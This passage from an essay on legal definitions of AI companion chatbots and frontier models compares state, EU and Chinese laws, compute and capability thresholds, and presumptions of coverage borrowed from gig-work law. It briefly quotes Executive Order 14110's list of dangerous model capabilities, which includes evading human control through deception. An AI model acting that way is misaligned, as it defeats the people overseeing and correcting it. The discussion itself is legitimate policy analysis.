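| California, SB 243 | "Capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Friend apps and probably general-purpose assistants | Bots used only for customer service and certain business tasks, limited game characters, simple voice assistants |
| New York, 2025 | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Chatbots that do all three | Customer service, internal tools, products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |
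| New York, minors, from 2027 | "Ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | Nearly every generative chatbot | Internal tools, and customer-service or research bots that cannot leave their subject |
| Colorado, from 2027 | "Primarily simulates human conversation", with adaptive replies | Most public chatbots | Chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | Human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship | Friend apps and probably general-purpose assistants | Chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions |
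| China, 2026 | "Continuous emotional interaction services" | Services offering care, companionship or support | Customer service, education, work and research tools without such interaction |

### Ability, default behaviour and actual use

These laws mix three ideas that lead to different classifications of the same product: its abilities, its default behaviour and its actual uses. A chatbot's abilities are everything a user could get it to do. Its default behaviour is how it acts when nobody has changed a setting or asked for anything unusual. Its actual uses depend on its users.

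A hypothetical general-purpose assistant remembers earlier conversations unless the user turns memory off. It replies kindly when someone is upset but never raises a personal subject itself. Most of its users have it help with emails and code, but one in fifty talks to it about their life nearly every night.

Under an ability test, the law covers this assistant for everyone, including the programmers, because it could keep up a relationship with any of them. SB 243 appears to work this way. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads it to mean that a chatbot's purpose matters only if an exemption applies. The exemption for bots "used only for" technical assistance and similar tasks wouldn't cover this assistant, since one user in fifty confides in it. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, also practising lawyers, object that the definition is too broad and might easily cover ordinary assistants. Switching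 memory off by default would probably not take the assistant outside the law either, because any user could still turn it into a companion with one tap.

If the company removed memory altogether, the answer would be less clear. The assistant could no longer sustain a relationship from one day to the next, but it could still comfort a lonely person for an evening. SB 243 also leaves open what counts as being "capable". The underlying language model might play a devoted boyfriend if allowed to, while the product blocks every such request. The statute regulates the chatbot that people can use, so a block should count as removing the capability only if users can't easily get around it.

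A default-behaviour test would exclude an assistant that never asks unprompted emotional questions. New York's 2025 definition comes closest to such a test. If a user tells the assistant to ask her every night how she is coping, it starts emotional conversations, but only because she arranged them. Her instruction may count as the prompt, in which case the law doesn't cover the assistant even though it behaves like a companion app for her.

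A test of actual use would protect the one user in fifty without regulating the programmers' use. It fits the harm best but is the hardest to apply. Nobody knows how people will use a chatbot until after its release, and the company can find out only by monitoring private conversations. The law would also cover the same product for some users but not others.

None of the definitions in the table relies mainly on actual use, but the exemptions do refer to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out that one chatbot may handle customer support and chat about other things. Many bills don't specify whether an exemption then depends on the chatbot's main purpose or on everything it does. China applies actual use in a more workable way, to set duties for services that the measures already cover. A provider that discovers signs of overdependence in a user must remind them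 that the content comes from an AI.

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's ability test to decide which chatbots it covers, but defines the harms that companies must assess as those "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot. It protects children largely through default settings. From July 2027, a chatbot open to children must start with notifications off, a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, and "persistent conversational memory" disabled. Only a parent can change these settings, although users of 16 and over may have memory if the company adds effective safeguards. The law therefore covers general-purpose assistants but lets them keep serving children with their riskier features turned off.

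A company could exploit even the definition of persistent memory, which excludes information needed to "enable user preferences", including educational settings. The study helper could store a girl's preference for short explanations without that counting as persistent memory. Its maker might try to argue that a note reading "anxious since her parents separated, prefers gentle encouragement" is also an educational preference.

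### Defining frontier models by capability

Drafters of frontier laws have turned to capability because compute thresholds weaken as better training methods let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. Defining a model by its capabilities removes one of those proxies.

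President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, began with such a definition. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, useful in many contexts and containing "at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
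- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- evading human control through deception

This definition was hard to escape because it covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous skill, and it applied even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing that skill. A company therefore couldn't leave the category by training its chatbot to refuse questions about viruses if a little extra training would undo the refusals. The size requirement was easier to avoid, because a developer could distil a dangerous model to eight billion parameters and fall outside the definition, even if the smaller model kept the dangerous skill.

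In practice, the order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and used compute thresholds in the meantime, instead of leaving the reporting duties to this definition. To address a specific danger, the drafters set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined compute with general capability in its definition of covered models. The version the state senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained above that figure in 2024, as measured on common benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks).

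This alternative test addresses the problem of better methods. If a developer in 2027 matched such a model with far fewer operations, the new model would fall below the numerical threshold but still meet the alternative test. The test is based on what one could expect, so a developer could also apply it before training, when nobody can yet measure the result.

The comparison year stays fixed at 2024, though. If training efficiency kept doubling every nine months, a developer in 2033 would need only about 2.4 × 10^22 operations to match the 2024 benchmark, which would cost around $17,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A law meant for a handful of companies would then apply to hobbyists. Distillation might also defeat the test, because the wording ties expected performance to the "quantity of computing power" used in training. The maker of a small distilled model could argue that nobody would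 expect such performance from its training compute alone, since its skill came from the larger model.

After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, California's lawmakers replaced the alternative test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI's paper notes that this reversed the test's effect, since the May version extended the bill to cheap but capable models and the final version excluded cheap models even if they exceeded the compute threshold.

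Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. Training compute above the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. A model can also qualify based on an evaluation using technical tools and benchmarks, or the European Commission can designate it using criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of users.

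A definition that compares models with the most advanced ones of the day keeps hobbyists out of the law permanently. But a model that matched the leaders in 2026 may be well behind them by 2028 and still be just as able to help with a cyberattack. The moving comparison also favours companies content to stay a year behind the leaders, which can most easily avoid a compute threshold as well. If such a company's model uses 9 × 10^24 operations and trails the leaders on benchmarks, neither the compute presumption nor a literal reading of "most advanced" covers it. The Commission could still cover it by using its power to designate models with equivalent impact, for instance because millions of people use the model.

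The Executive Order and the EU Act also measure different things. The EU Act compares general ability, so a model that is superb at mathematics and useless for weapons work could qualify. The order's definition was based on particular dangerous skills, which is closer to what legislators fear. It also gives developers a better way to avoid being covered, because removing those skills achieves the law's aim if the removal lasts.

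### How vague the words are

Many of these phrases are vague. SB 243 doesn't define "social needs", and a chess program might meet some of them for a lonely player. The law narrows the phrase by mentioning human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship, but it introduces them with "including", so a court could treat them as examples or as requirements. Bass, Berry & Sims' description of the law joins the two with "or", while the statute uses "and".

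Listing behaviours makes a definition more precise, but the terms can still be ambiguous. It is unclear whether "How did the exam go?" is an "emotion-based question". New York's law for minors forbids "flattery or sycophancy", and a tutor that praises a weak essay to keep a child from giving up might break it. Executive Order 14110 required "high levels of performance" without specifying a number.

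How much an unclear definition matters depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. Under SB 243, writing a suicide protocol and adding a notice costs less than a lawsuit over the meaning of "social needs", so a cautious maker of a general-purpose assistant would comply even if unsure whether it is covered. In Connecticut, a company that wrongly assumes it is not covered may have offered minors a product they were not allowed to use, so it has far more reason to dispute the definition's wording or to bar minors altogether.

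Some texts provide ways to settle doubts in advance. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law for minors. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026, but the parts that Tobey and colleagues describe explain what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard and don't address the definition. The EU pairs its vague comparison with the 10^25 figure, so a developer whose model exceeds it knows the model's status. For frontier models, the remaining doubt is whether evaluators can measure capabilities reliably enough to decide coverage, and they generally can't measure them until training is over.

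### Switching off one behaviour

When a definition is a precise list, a company knows exactly what to remove. Under New York's 2025 definition, the study helper's maker can replace the evening question about the girl's parents with a button labelled "Talk about your day". When she taps it, the chatbot still remembers everything and talks for an hour. It now does only two of the three listed things, so the law no longer covers it. As with Uber's 2020 features, the company can make the change in one update and reverse it in another.

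A definition that joins three required behaviours with "and" is cheap to avoid, because a company can escape the law by dropping any one of them and will choose the one that earns the least. The study helper's maker may earn too much from memory to give it up just to avoid the law. But if the unprompted questions bring in $300,000, the company can drop those instead, and leaving the law costs it $300,000 however much memory earns.

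Drafters have tried several fixes. According to Gluck and Fryc, bills in Virginia and Tennessee copied New York's list but didn't require the unprompted questions to be emotional, so "Ready for tomorrow's quiz?" would also count. That makes it harder for a company to drop the second item to avoid the definition, because a tutoring company wants its app to send such messages. California uses an ability test instead of a list, but that test has the vagueness described above.

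New York's law for minors deals with reclassification most thoroughly. It covers nearly every generative chatbot, so a company that removes a listed feature is complying with the law, not escaping it. The study helper's maker must delete the evening question, but the ban on using personal information from earlier sessions still applies. The attorney general can also add any other design feature that simulates companionship to the list, so the law can be extended to behaviours that don't exist yet.

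The same law's exemptions for customer service and for efficiency, research or technical help apply only if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". To be exempt as a research assistant, the study helper would have to refuse to discuss the girl's parents. The law also requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would otherwise frustrate recovery.

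Precise wording still leaves gaps. The rule on memory forbids using personal information that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or "in any previous user session", but the law doesn't define a session. If the app keeps one session open all day and a girl mentions a quarrel at breakfast, the chatbot could ask how she feels about it at dinner, less than twelve hours later. The separate ban on unprompted emotional questions should stop that message, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from bringing up the quarrel once she had started talking about her day.

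## Presuming coverage and making the company disprove it

Under most of the definitions described so far, a regulator must show that a system is covered. A law can instead presume coverage and make the company prove that its system falls outside the definition, much as California's courts have presumed workers to be employees since *Dynamex*.

One reason to presume coverage is that the company holds the evidence. The study helper's maker knows what the app stores about each girl, how often it messages her late at night and how many pupils talk to it about things other than school. A regulator with a test account sees only its own conversations. Couriers and drivers face the same imbalance. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, puts the burden of proof on platforms because they have "a complete overview of all factual elements",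 including the algorithms that manage the work.

A presumption also removes the advantage that a company may gain by testing little under a law like Connecticut's. To prove that its chatbot doesn't form relationships with users, the company would need measurements from testing.

Some cases will stay doubtful whatever anyone measures. Presuming coverage in these cases makes sense because a company that is wrongly covered only pays for a suicide protocol or a safety report until it proves its case, while wrongly leaving out a chatbot may harm a child who uses it. This argument gets weaker as the duties get heavier. When coverage means shutting out everyone under 18, a wrong presumption can also take a useful tutor away from many pupils.

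### What "and" does in each kind of test

The ABC test and New York's 2025 definition of an AI companion both join three conditions with "and", which makes coverage harder to avoid under the ABC test but easier to avoid under New York's definition. Under the ABC test, a company must prove all three conditions to avoid coverage, so it remains covered if it fails to prove any one of them. New York's definition covers a chatbot only if it does three things, so a company can avoid coverage by removing one.

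| How many of the three statements are true | ABC test: what the company must prove | New York's list: what the chatbot must do |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Not covered | Covered |
| Two | Covered | Not covered |
| One | Covered | Not covered |
| None | Covered | Not covered |

Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations. The ABC test covers the company in seven of them, and New York's list covers the chatbot in one. In logical terms, the ABC test applies when

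not (A and B and C), which is the same as (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

Adding a fourth item to New York's list would narrow the law, while adding a fourth prong to the ABC test would widen it.

Presuming coverage makes the law more expensive to avoid. Suppose the study helper earns $5 million a year from memory, $2 million from its conversations about pupils' personal lives and $300,000 from its unprompted emotional questions, and complying with the law costs $4 million. Under New York's list, the maker can escape the law by dropping the questions, which loses it $300,000. If it had to prove that the chatbot did none of the three things, it would have to give up $7.3 million to escape, so it would comply.

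Whether a law requires all three things or only one is a separate choice from who must prove them. A law could cover any chatbot that does at least one of the three and still leave the proof to the regulator. Suppose the study helper does all three, and the regulator has an 80 percent chance of proving each one, independently of the others. It would prove all three only about 51 percent of the time, but it would prove at least one more than 99 percent of the time, so a presumption would add almost nothing to a law that requires only one. A presumption would help more if the facts were hidden and the chance of proving each were only 20 percent, because the regulator would then prove at least one only about 49 percent of the time.

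A presumption of coverage is most useful when coverage depends on facts that outsiders can't easily see. Anyone can check whether a chatbot asks emotional questions, but usually only the developer knows what data it used to train a model.

### The EU AI Act's presumption for large models

Crossing the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, under Article 51, that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text of the next article, lets the provider argue otherwise. Together with the European Commission's guidelines, it sets out this procedure:

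1. In the notification due within two weeks, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.
2. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and advises providers to add details such as the model's size, data and expected use of tools.
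3. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it sends the provider a draft decision, hears its reply and gives it access to the file.
4. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. The provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The provider carries the burden throughout. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the guidelines add that these must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising some doubt is not enough. But the guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

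A provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that it matches them but has unusual characteristics that make it safe. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

A company must keep complying with the duties while it disputes the presumption, so it has little reason to prolong the dispute. This is an important improvement on California's experience, where Uber and Lyft kept treating drivers as contractors for more than two years after *Dynamex* while they disputed the presumption in court.

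The comparison with the most advanced models makes the presumption easier to rebut over time. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027. A provider whose model used 1.4 × 10^25 operations could then point to those models, each trained with at least seven times as much compute. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so this provider might well rebut the presumption.

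Below the threshold, the burden moves to the Commission, which has to justify a designation using the Act's criteria. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

No provider is publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption, although the Commission has been able to decide such cases since August 2025. An attempt could easily go unnoticed because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives. A successful rebuttal might show up only as a model missing from the list.

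Enforcement has barely started. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal knowledge. The presumption only partly resolves this objection, because it makes a provider produce evidence but still lets the provider choose most of the tests. The AI Office can check the results by running its own evaluations.

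### The presumption of employment in the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive gave EU member states until December 2, 2026 to put a presumption of employment into national law. The presumption applies when a court or authority finds "facts indicating direction and control". The platform must then prove that the relationship isn't employment under national law. Courts must look mainly at how the work is done, including how software organises it, regardless of what the contract calls the worker.

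The presumption is weaker than California's, which applies from the outset. A European courier must first show that the platform has some control over her, and if national law also defines employment by control, she may have to prove much of what the presumption was supposed to spare her from proving. The directive tries to prevent this by forbidding burdensome requirements and making platforms tell workers how their automated systems reach decisions. But a platform can still loosen its control through an app update, as Uber did in 2020.

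There is good reason to require some facts before presuming coverage. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as a contractor (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A presumption that covered every contractor on every platform could therefore be wrong more often than right.

Earlier drafts were more specific about those facts. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, any two of which would have raised the presumption. A platform that showed all five would have had to remove four to avoid it. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's implementation, notes that the final text leaves the details to member states. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) says that every draft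 had contained an EU-wide presumption, which the negotiators replaced with a duty on each state to create its own.

The presumption doesn't apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a state chooses to extend it, so a platform could owe a courier the minimum wage and still dispute her insurance contributions. It also doesn't cover work done before December 2, 2026.

Platforms can also place another company between themselves and their couriers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) treats subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. It supports a call by the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ their workers directly. The directive requires EU member states to give subcontracted workers the same protection as others, but lets each member state decide how.

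Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten more states had finished consultations or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft.

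The Commission urged the states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay on a directive protecting whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Most couriers in the EU can't yet rely on the directive's presumption, and nobody knows how platforms will respond to it.

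### An illustrative test for companion systems

The two tests that follow are illustrations of how the ABC approach might work for AI, and they don't come from any bill. As in the directive, each needs a threshold fact, or the law would presume that a calculator is a friend. For companion systems, the threshold could be that members of the public can hold open-ended conversations with the software. The law would then presume that it is a companion system unless the company proves all three of these statements:

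- **A:** in its settings and in practice, the system doesn't start conversations about the user's real life or feelings, and doesn't profess affection for the user.
- **B:** personal conversation is outside the service. If a user mentions a private trouble, the system replies briefly, points to help if necessary and returns to its subject.
- **C:** no more than one regular user in a hundred talks to it about their personal life in most weeks.

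The general-purpose assistant from the previous section remembers conversations and never raises personal subjects, but one user in fifty confides in it nearly every night.

| Product | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Met | Not met, because it will discuss anything | Not met, because 2 percent confide in it | Companion system |
| Character-chat app with a devoted "boyfriend" | Not met | Not met | Not met | Companion system |
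| Shop's support bot that sticks to orders and returns | Met | Met | Met | Outside |
| Blacksmith in a fantasy game who talks only about swords and quests | Met | Met | Met | Outside |

The assistant's maker couldn't avoid coverage by switching off memory, because none of the statements depends on it. The company would have to stop the assistant from discussing people's lives at all, which would make it a worse product because it wouldn't help with things like a difficult letter to a sister. B works like its counterpart in employment law because it depends on what the company offers its customers. The study helper's maker could meet A by deleting the evening question about the girl's parents, but it would still fail B if the chatbot talked about them for an hour when she brought them up.

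The support bot's result depends on how the shop built it. If the shop connected its website to a general model and added only a line of instructions, a lonely customer might get the bot talking about his divorce. The bot would then fail B, and the shop would have to restrict it or comply.

The game is a harder case. Suppose the studio adds a character who falls in love with the player's hero. The studio would argue that the character loves a fictional knight, not the teenager playing. A drafter could accept that argument as long as the character never refers to the player's own life, which a tester can check. The game would still fail C if many players started telling the character about their own lives.

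C is the most awkward statement to prove, because a company may have to analyse private conversations to know what people discuss. For a simple support bot, the length and frequency of visits might be enough. If almost everybody talks to it once for four minutes, few people can be relying on it for companionship. A new product has no usage data, so a law would have to accept test results at launch and require usage data some months later.

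### An illustrative test for frontier models

For frontier models, the threshold could be a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 operations. The law would presume that this is a frontier model unless the developer proves that:

- **A:** training used no more than 10^26 operations in total.
- **B:** with its safeguards removed, the model is clearly weaker at dangerous tasks than models above that figure.
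- **C:** the developer didn't derive it from a model above that figure, whether by reusing its parameters, training on text generated by it for that purpose or imitating its predictions.

The small distilled model from the section on compute used 6 × 10^24 operations, and a tenth of its training text came from a large model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The small model easily meets A but fails C, so the law covers it whatever the developer shows about B. Under the EU's rules, no presumption would arise, so the Commission would have to make the case for designating it.

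C needs a limit because the public internet is full of chatbot-written text, and no developer could prove that it used none of it. The Commission's guidelines similarly don't count the compute spent on publicly accessible synthetic text, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. C therefore applies only to text that a developer generated or obtained from a model for training. The developer knows whether it did this, but a regulator can rarely tell from the finished model.

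C also covers too much. If a developer used 3 × 10^24 operations to distil a modest phone assistant from the same large model, the law would cover the assistant even if it were useless for planning an attack. The drafter could let a developer escape coverage by proving B alone, but coverage would then depend entirely on capability tests, which the developer may run itself. It is probably better to cover the phone assistant and ask little of its developer beyond the test results.

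The threshold would also become outdated, like the others. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^24 operations in about five years.

### Proving a negative

Companies will object that nobody can prove a negative. An assistant's maker can't show that the assistant will never flirt with a lonely user, because the possible conversations are endless. The objection is fair when a condition is badly written, but a drafter can mostly avoid it by asking for ordinary facts, such as compute records, product settings and the share of users who confide in a chatbot, and by requiring proof only that something is more likely than not. The exception is B in the frontier test, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may not have tried the right method.

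The burden also falls on honest companies. Suppose a company meets all three conditions and has a 90 percent chance of proving each, independently of the others. It would prove all three only about 73 percent of the time, so the law would wrongly cover it in more than a quarter of cases. Letting the company return with better evidence would reduce these errors. Keeping the number of conditions small would also help, because each condition added to catch evasive companies will catch more honest ones too.

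### The cost to small firms

Proving that a product isn't covered costs roughly the same for a company of any size, so the burden is heaviest for small ones. A shop that pays $200 a month for a support bot can't spend $20,000 to show that the bot isn't a companion. Maldonado describes unnecessary coverage as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030.

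The bot's supplier could prove once, for all its customers, that the law doesn't cover the bot. If it serves 5,000 shops, a $20,000 assessment costs $4 per shop. This works only if shops can't change the settings that exempt the bot.

A regulator could also keep a list of designs that need no further proof. American chemicals law works in a similar way. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the making of any "new" chemical, meaning one that isn't on the regulator's list. Companies don't have to prove again that a listed chemical isn't new. Exempting all small firms would be simpler, but it would also exempt a character-chat app with a few thousand devoted users.

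### Free speech in the United States

An American company could argue that a presumption makes it prove its right to speak. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California had required veterans to show that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government before they could get a tax exemption. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the veterans because people who carry that burden will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. A company that makes its chatbot refuse all personal conversation, to be sure of meeting B, would be doing the same.

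Requiring the company to write down its evidence also raises a free speech problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. The court thought the rule probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on harmful content. A law that asked only for facts, such as how long users spend with a chatbot, would be easier to defend.

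The state could reply that veterans' political beliefs are very different from a product's memory settings, and that telling users they are talking to a machine is a light duty. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

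Even so, American courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on what speech is about, as B does. Replacing B with a condition about features, such as memory and unprompted messages, would be safer in court. But a company can change those features in an update, whereas it can meet B only by giving up conversations that its customers want.

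## Regulating the company or the harm without defining the system

A presumption changes who has to prove what, but the law still has to describe a companion system or a frontier model. Some writers would leave that description out. One proposal would regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI, whatever their models' characteristics, and another would regulate harmful conduct without mentioning AI.

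### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another figure or count only spending on computing power.

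Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies according to features such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the company can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug law looks at each product, because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. In their view, an AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its systems while hundreds of millions of people may depend on them, and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate those systems.

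They also think a compute threshold forces legislators to settle too many technical questions. Legislators would have to decide whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether every conversation counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators could answer these questions, but each state might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to exploit the answers.

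Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be.

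Under this approach, the law doesn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. It could require a company to report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its systems, and sooner if the company made a decision likely to increase them substantially. The company's obligations would be the same whether it called the result a new model or an update.

The trigger still contains a definition of AI. The sample wording counts spending on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. A company that spends $1.1 billion a year might get under the threshold by booking some of its chips as general cloud infrastructure and some of its engineers as product staff, though one that spends $10 billion would not.

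A proposal in Lawfare has the same gap. It would legally require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory body, but somebody would still have to decide which companies are frontier developers.

### The mixture in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It uses a model's training compute to decide who is a "frontier developer" and the company's revenue to decide who is a "large" one. Some of its duties apply to the whole company and others to each model the company releases.

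Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered this kind of law, in which a model triggers duties for the whole company. They thought it could be a sensible intermediate step but would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute. For example, a company that trained ten models just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however much it earned. A trigger based on spending would probably cover it.

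A spending trigger would also be more likely to cover the new laboratory described earlier, which escapes SB 53's heavier duties because it earns almost nothing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, training its model with 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million, so salaries and experiments could easily bring its total spending above $1 billion.

### Why some would keep the model in the trigger

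The main defences of compute thresholds predate Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, but their arguments still apply to it. Heim and Koessler value compute because it correlates with capability and outsiders can check it. Spending is a weaker guide to capability, since a company can spend a billion dollars on salaries and failed experiments without producing a dangerous model. It is also harder to check, because a cloud provider can count a customer's operations but can't see how the customer divides its payroll between research and sales.

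*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's aim. To protect startups, a law can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To find models that could help hackers, it makes more sense to test how well models find software vulnerabilities. On this view, a threshold based on company spending suits a law about how the leading laboratories run themselves much better than a law about one dangerous capability, because a smaller company might have that capability too.

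*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. It concludes that the choice of threshold makes little difference to its audit scheme, as long as the law can change the threshold over time.

### Splitting the company

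Suppose a laboratory that spends $1.6 billion a year divides its research among four subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. The sample wording covers "an individual or entity", so read literally, it covers none of the four. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this kind of restructuring. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related firms, and banking regulators ask who controls a company. The few companies at the frontier would also find it hard to split up unnoticed.

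This is convincing for subsidiaries, and a drafter can make it explicit by adding up affiliates' spending, as SB 53 does with revenue. But a company can also work through businesses it doesn't own. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong 2026) gives the example of McDonald's, which accepts responsibility as an employer for only 105,000 of the more than a million workers in its American restaurants, largely because franchisees run most of the restaurants.

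An AI developer could similarly train a base model for $700 million and let an independent partner spend $500 million on reinforcement learning. Neither would pass a $1 billion spending threshold, and a rule about affiliates might not connect them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would connect them, because it defines the developer as whoever undertakes the process of creating a model, which can include several legal entities. But to apply that definition, a regulator must first identify the model they created together, the kind of question entity-based regulation was supposed to avoid.

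### Small companies with strong models

Small companies are a harder problem for the entity-based approach. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research that identifies four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities below a compute threshold. Some, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones, also save money. A company with a $40 million budget could download a strong open model, train it further on one dangerous subject and stay far below $1 billion.

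Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread well beyond the largest companies. Even then, they want special rules for the leading developers, because the newest capabilities will appear there first. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

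### Leaving AI out of the law

Schuett finds faults in existing definitions of AI and concludes that legislators shouldn't use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope. He would start from the risk and define what causes it. The cause might be a technical method such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving physical objects. A law could combine these, such as by covering police use of facial recognition based on supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples.

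Courts interpret vague words all the time, but Schuett argues that "AI" is unusually vague and that leaving its meaning to judges only passes the problem to them. He also notes that the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act depended little on its definition of AI, which he calls an "empty shell", because the draft's lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the law covered.

He found gaps in his alternative too. A definition based on an application can be precise without covering too much, but all three kinds of definition miss cases they should cover. He rated capabilities as precise partly because a machine either can move objects or can't. The dangerous skills of frontier models are a matter of degree, so definitions based on them mostly lose that precision.

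Garcia goes further in "When Not to Define AI", the closing essay of *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Aspen Digital's handbook for drafters. He asks drafters whether their law's aims depend on AI. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception existed before AI, so a law can often forbid them without naming a technology. He adds that terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision" often determine whom an AI law covers, and that they could sometimes do so without a definition of AI. He still thinks many laws need such a definition.

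The handbook's history of definitions gives him some support. After ChatGPT appeared, the OECD, an international economic organisation, revised its definition of AI to cover the new systems. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 federal bill on automated decisions, needed no update.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the technology. A model that generates text can write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with different risks. A law that covers all such models can rely only on what they share, such as size and training compute, so its rules become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The paper recommends regulating uses and effects and keeping technical measures to a minimum.

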